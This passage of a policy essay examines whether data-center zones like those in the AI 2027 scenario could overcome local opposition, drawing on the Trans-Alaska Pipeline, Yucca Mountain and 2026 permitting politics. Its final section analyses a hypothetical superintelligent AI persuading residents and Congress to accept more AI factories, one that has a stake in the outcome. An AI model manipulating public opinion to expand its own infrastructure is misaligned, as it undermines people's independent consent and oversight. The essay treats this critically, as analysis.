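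The Trans-Alaska Pipeline is a closer precedent, because private companies built it. They proposed it in 1969, and in April 1970 a federal judge halted it, partly because the government had not finished a NEPA study. In July 1973 the Senate voted to bar further NEPA lawsuits over the pipeline, with the vice president breaking a tie. Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States in October, and by mid-November both chambers had passed the final law by large margins. The embargo made passage easier, but the bar on lawsuits covered only one named project, whose impact statement was already complete. Oil reached the end of the pipeline in 1977.

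Payment mattered in Alaska too, where Native land claims had also stood in the way until Congress settled them in 1971 with nearly $1 billion and about 44 million acres. Data center developers now offer "good neighbor" agreements, which Mondaq reports have calmed some resistance. Evidence from wind and solar is encouraging but indirect. Heatmap's *The Energy Transition Needs More Policy, Not Less*, an opinion piece in favor of such agreements, reports that three-quarters of developers in those industries agree that more community engagement reduces cancellations.

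The industry can afford far more than it pays now. An analysis that Mint cites estimates that the grid costs in the 2026 act could reach $6 billion a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $725 billion in capital spending that the largest American technology companies planned for 2026. In a robot economy that doubles every year, companies could give each nearby household a large annual payment and barely slow their growth. Payments are less likely to persuade people who object to AI itself, and may not compensate someone who has to leave their home.

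Remote sites reduce noise and put fewer people near the exhaust, but they can still face political opposition. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, on federal land in the Nevada desert, as the only candidate for a national nuclear waste store. Nevada formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection within months. The state kept fighting, its senator Harry Reid became majority leader, and the Obama administration stopped the project. The site still holds no waste. A data center is much less frightening than nuclear waste and takes far less time to build, so a developer might finish before the politics changed. But remote sites still drew opposition in 2026, when Oregon's two senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands to the permitting bill, as Scripps News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs* (2026) reported.

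### Whether a persuasive AI could win consent

*AI 2027* combines a war scare with a very capable advocate, Agent-5, but claims that the skill of a typical corporate lobbyist would be enough. Events in Washington in 2026 give that claim some support. Large technology companies backed the permitting bill, and Congress passed it within a month after an election that went badly for data centers. The concessions were modest, and the bill's opponents were divided because many of them wanted power lines for clean energy.

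Lobbying and advertising did much worse with the public. AI companies spent millions on Ohio races, according to The New Republic, but Ohio voters approved 21 local restrictions. Slade and colleagues put Elon Musk's spending on Texas elections at $224 million, but both of his preferred candidates lost. If states and counties kept their present powers, the zones would need public acceptance that an ordinary lobbyist can't deliver.

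A superintelligent AI might do far better, because it could talk to every resident individually, find the compromise each town would accept and redesign the site overnight to fit. Public opinion also turned against data centers quickly, so it might turn back quickly under a foreign threat. But the AI would first have to understand the residents, and today's methods can fail badly at this. In an early experiment, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to answer a survey as 1,000 imaginary residents of Taylor County, Texas. Nearly 44 percent of the simulated residents favored a new data center, 54 percent were neutral and about 2 percent were opposed. Real polls the following year found majorities opposed. The comparison is rough, since those polls covered other places and asked different questions, and a far more capable AI might not repeat the mistake.

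People would also know that an AI arguing for more AI factories has an interest in the outcome. Denning (2026) notes in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* that some opponents already object to data centers because they fear AI will take their jobs. In *AI 2027*, that fear has come true for many people by the time the zones open. High pay inside the zones might win over some of those who lost their jobs, but the scenario gives no reason why the rest would accept a factory nearby.

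State and local opposition is a harder problem in the slowdown ending, because the zones open in an election year when most voters want AI development to stop. To open them without the consent of states and counties, the president would need Congress to remove those governments' power to refuse. An AI adviser would find it easier to persuade a few hundred members of Congress than over 3,000 county governments, but every House member who voted for the law would be up for election that November.
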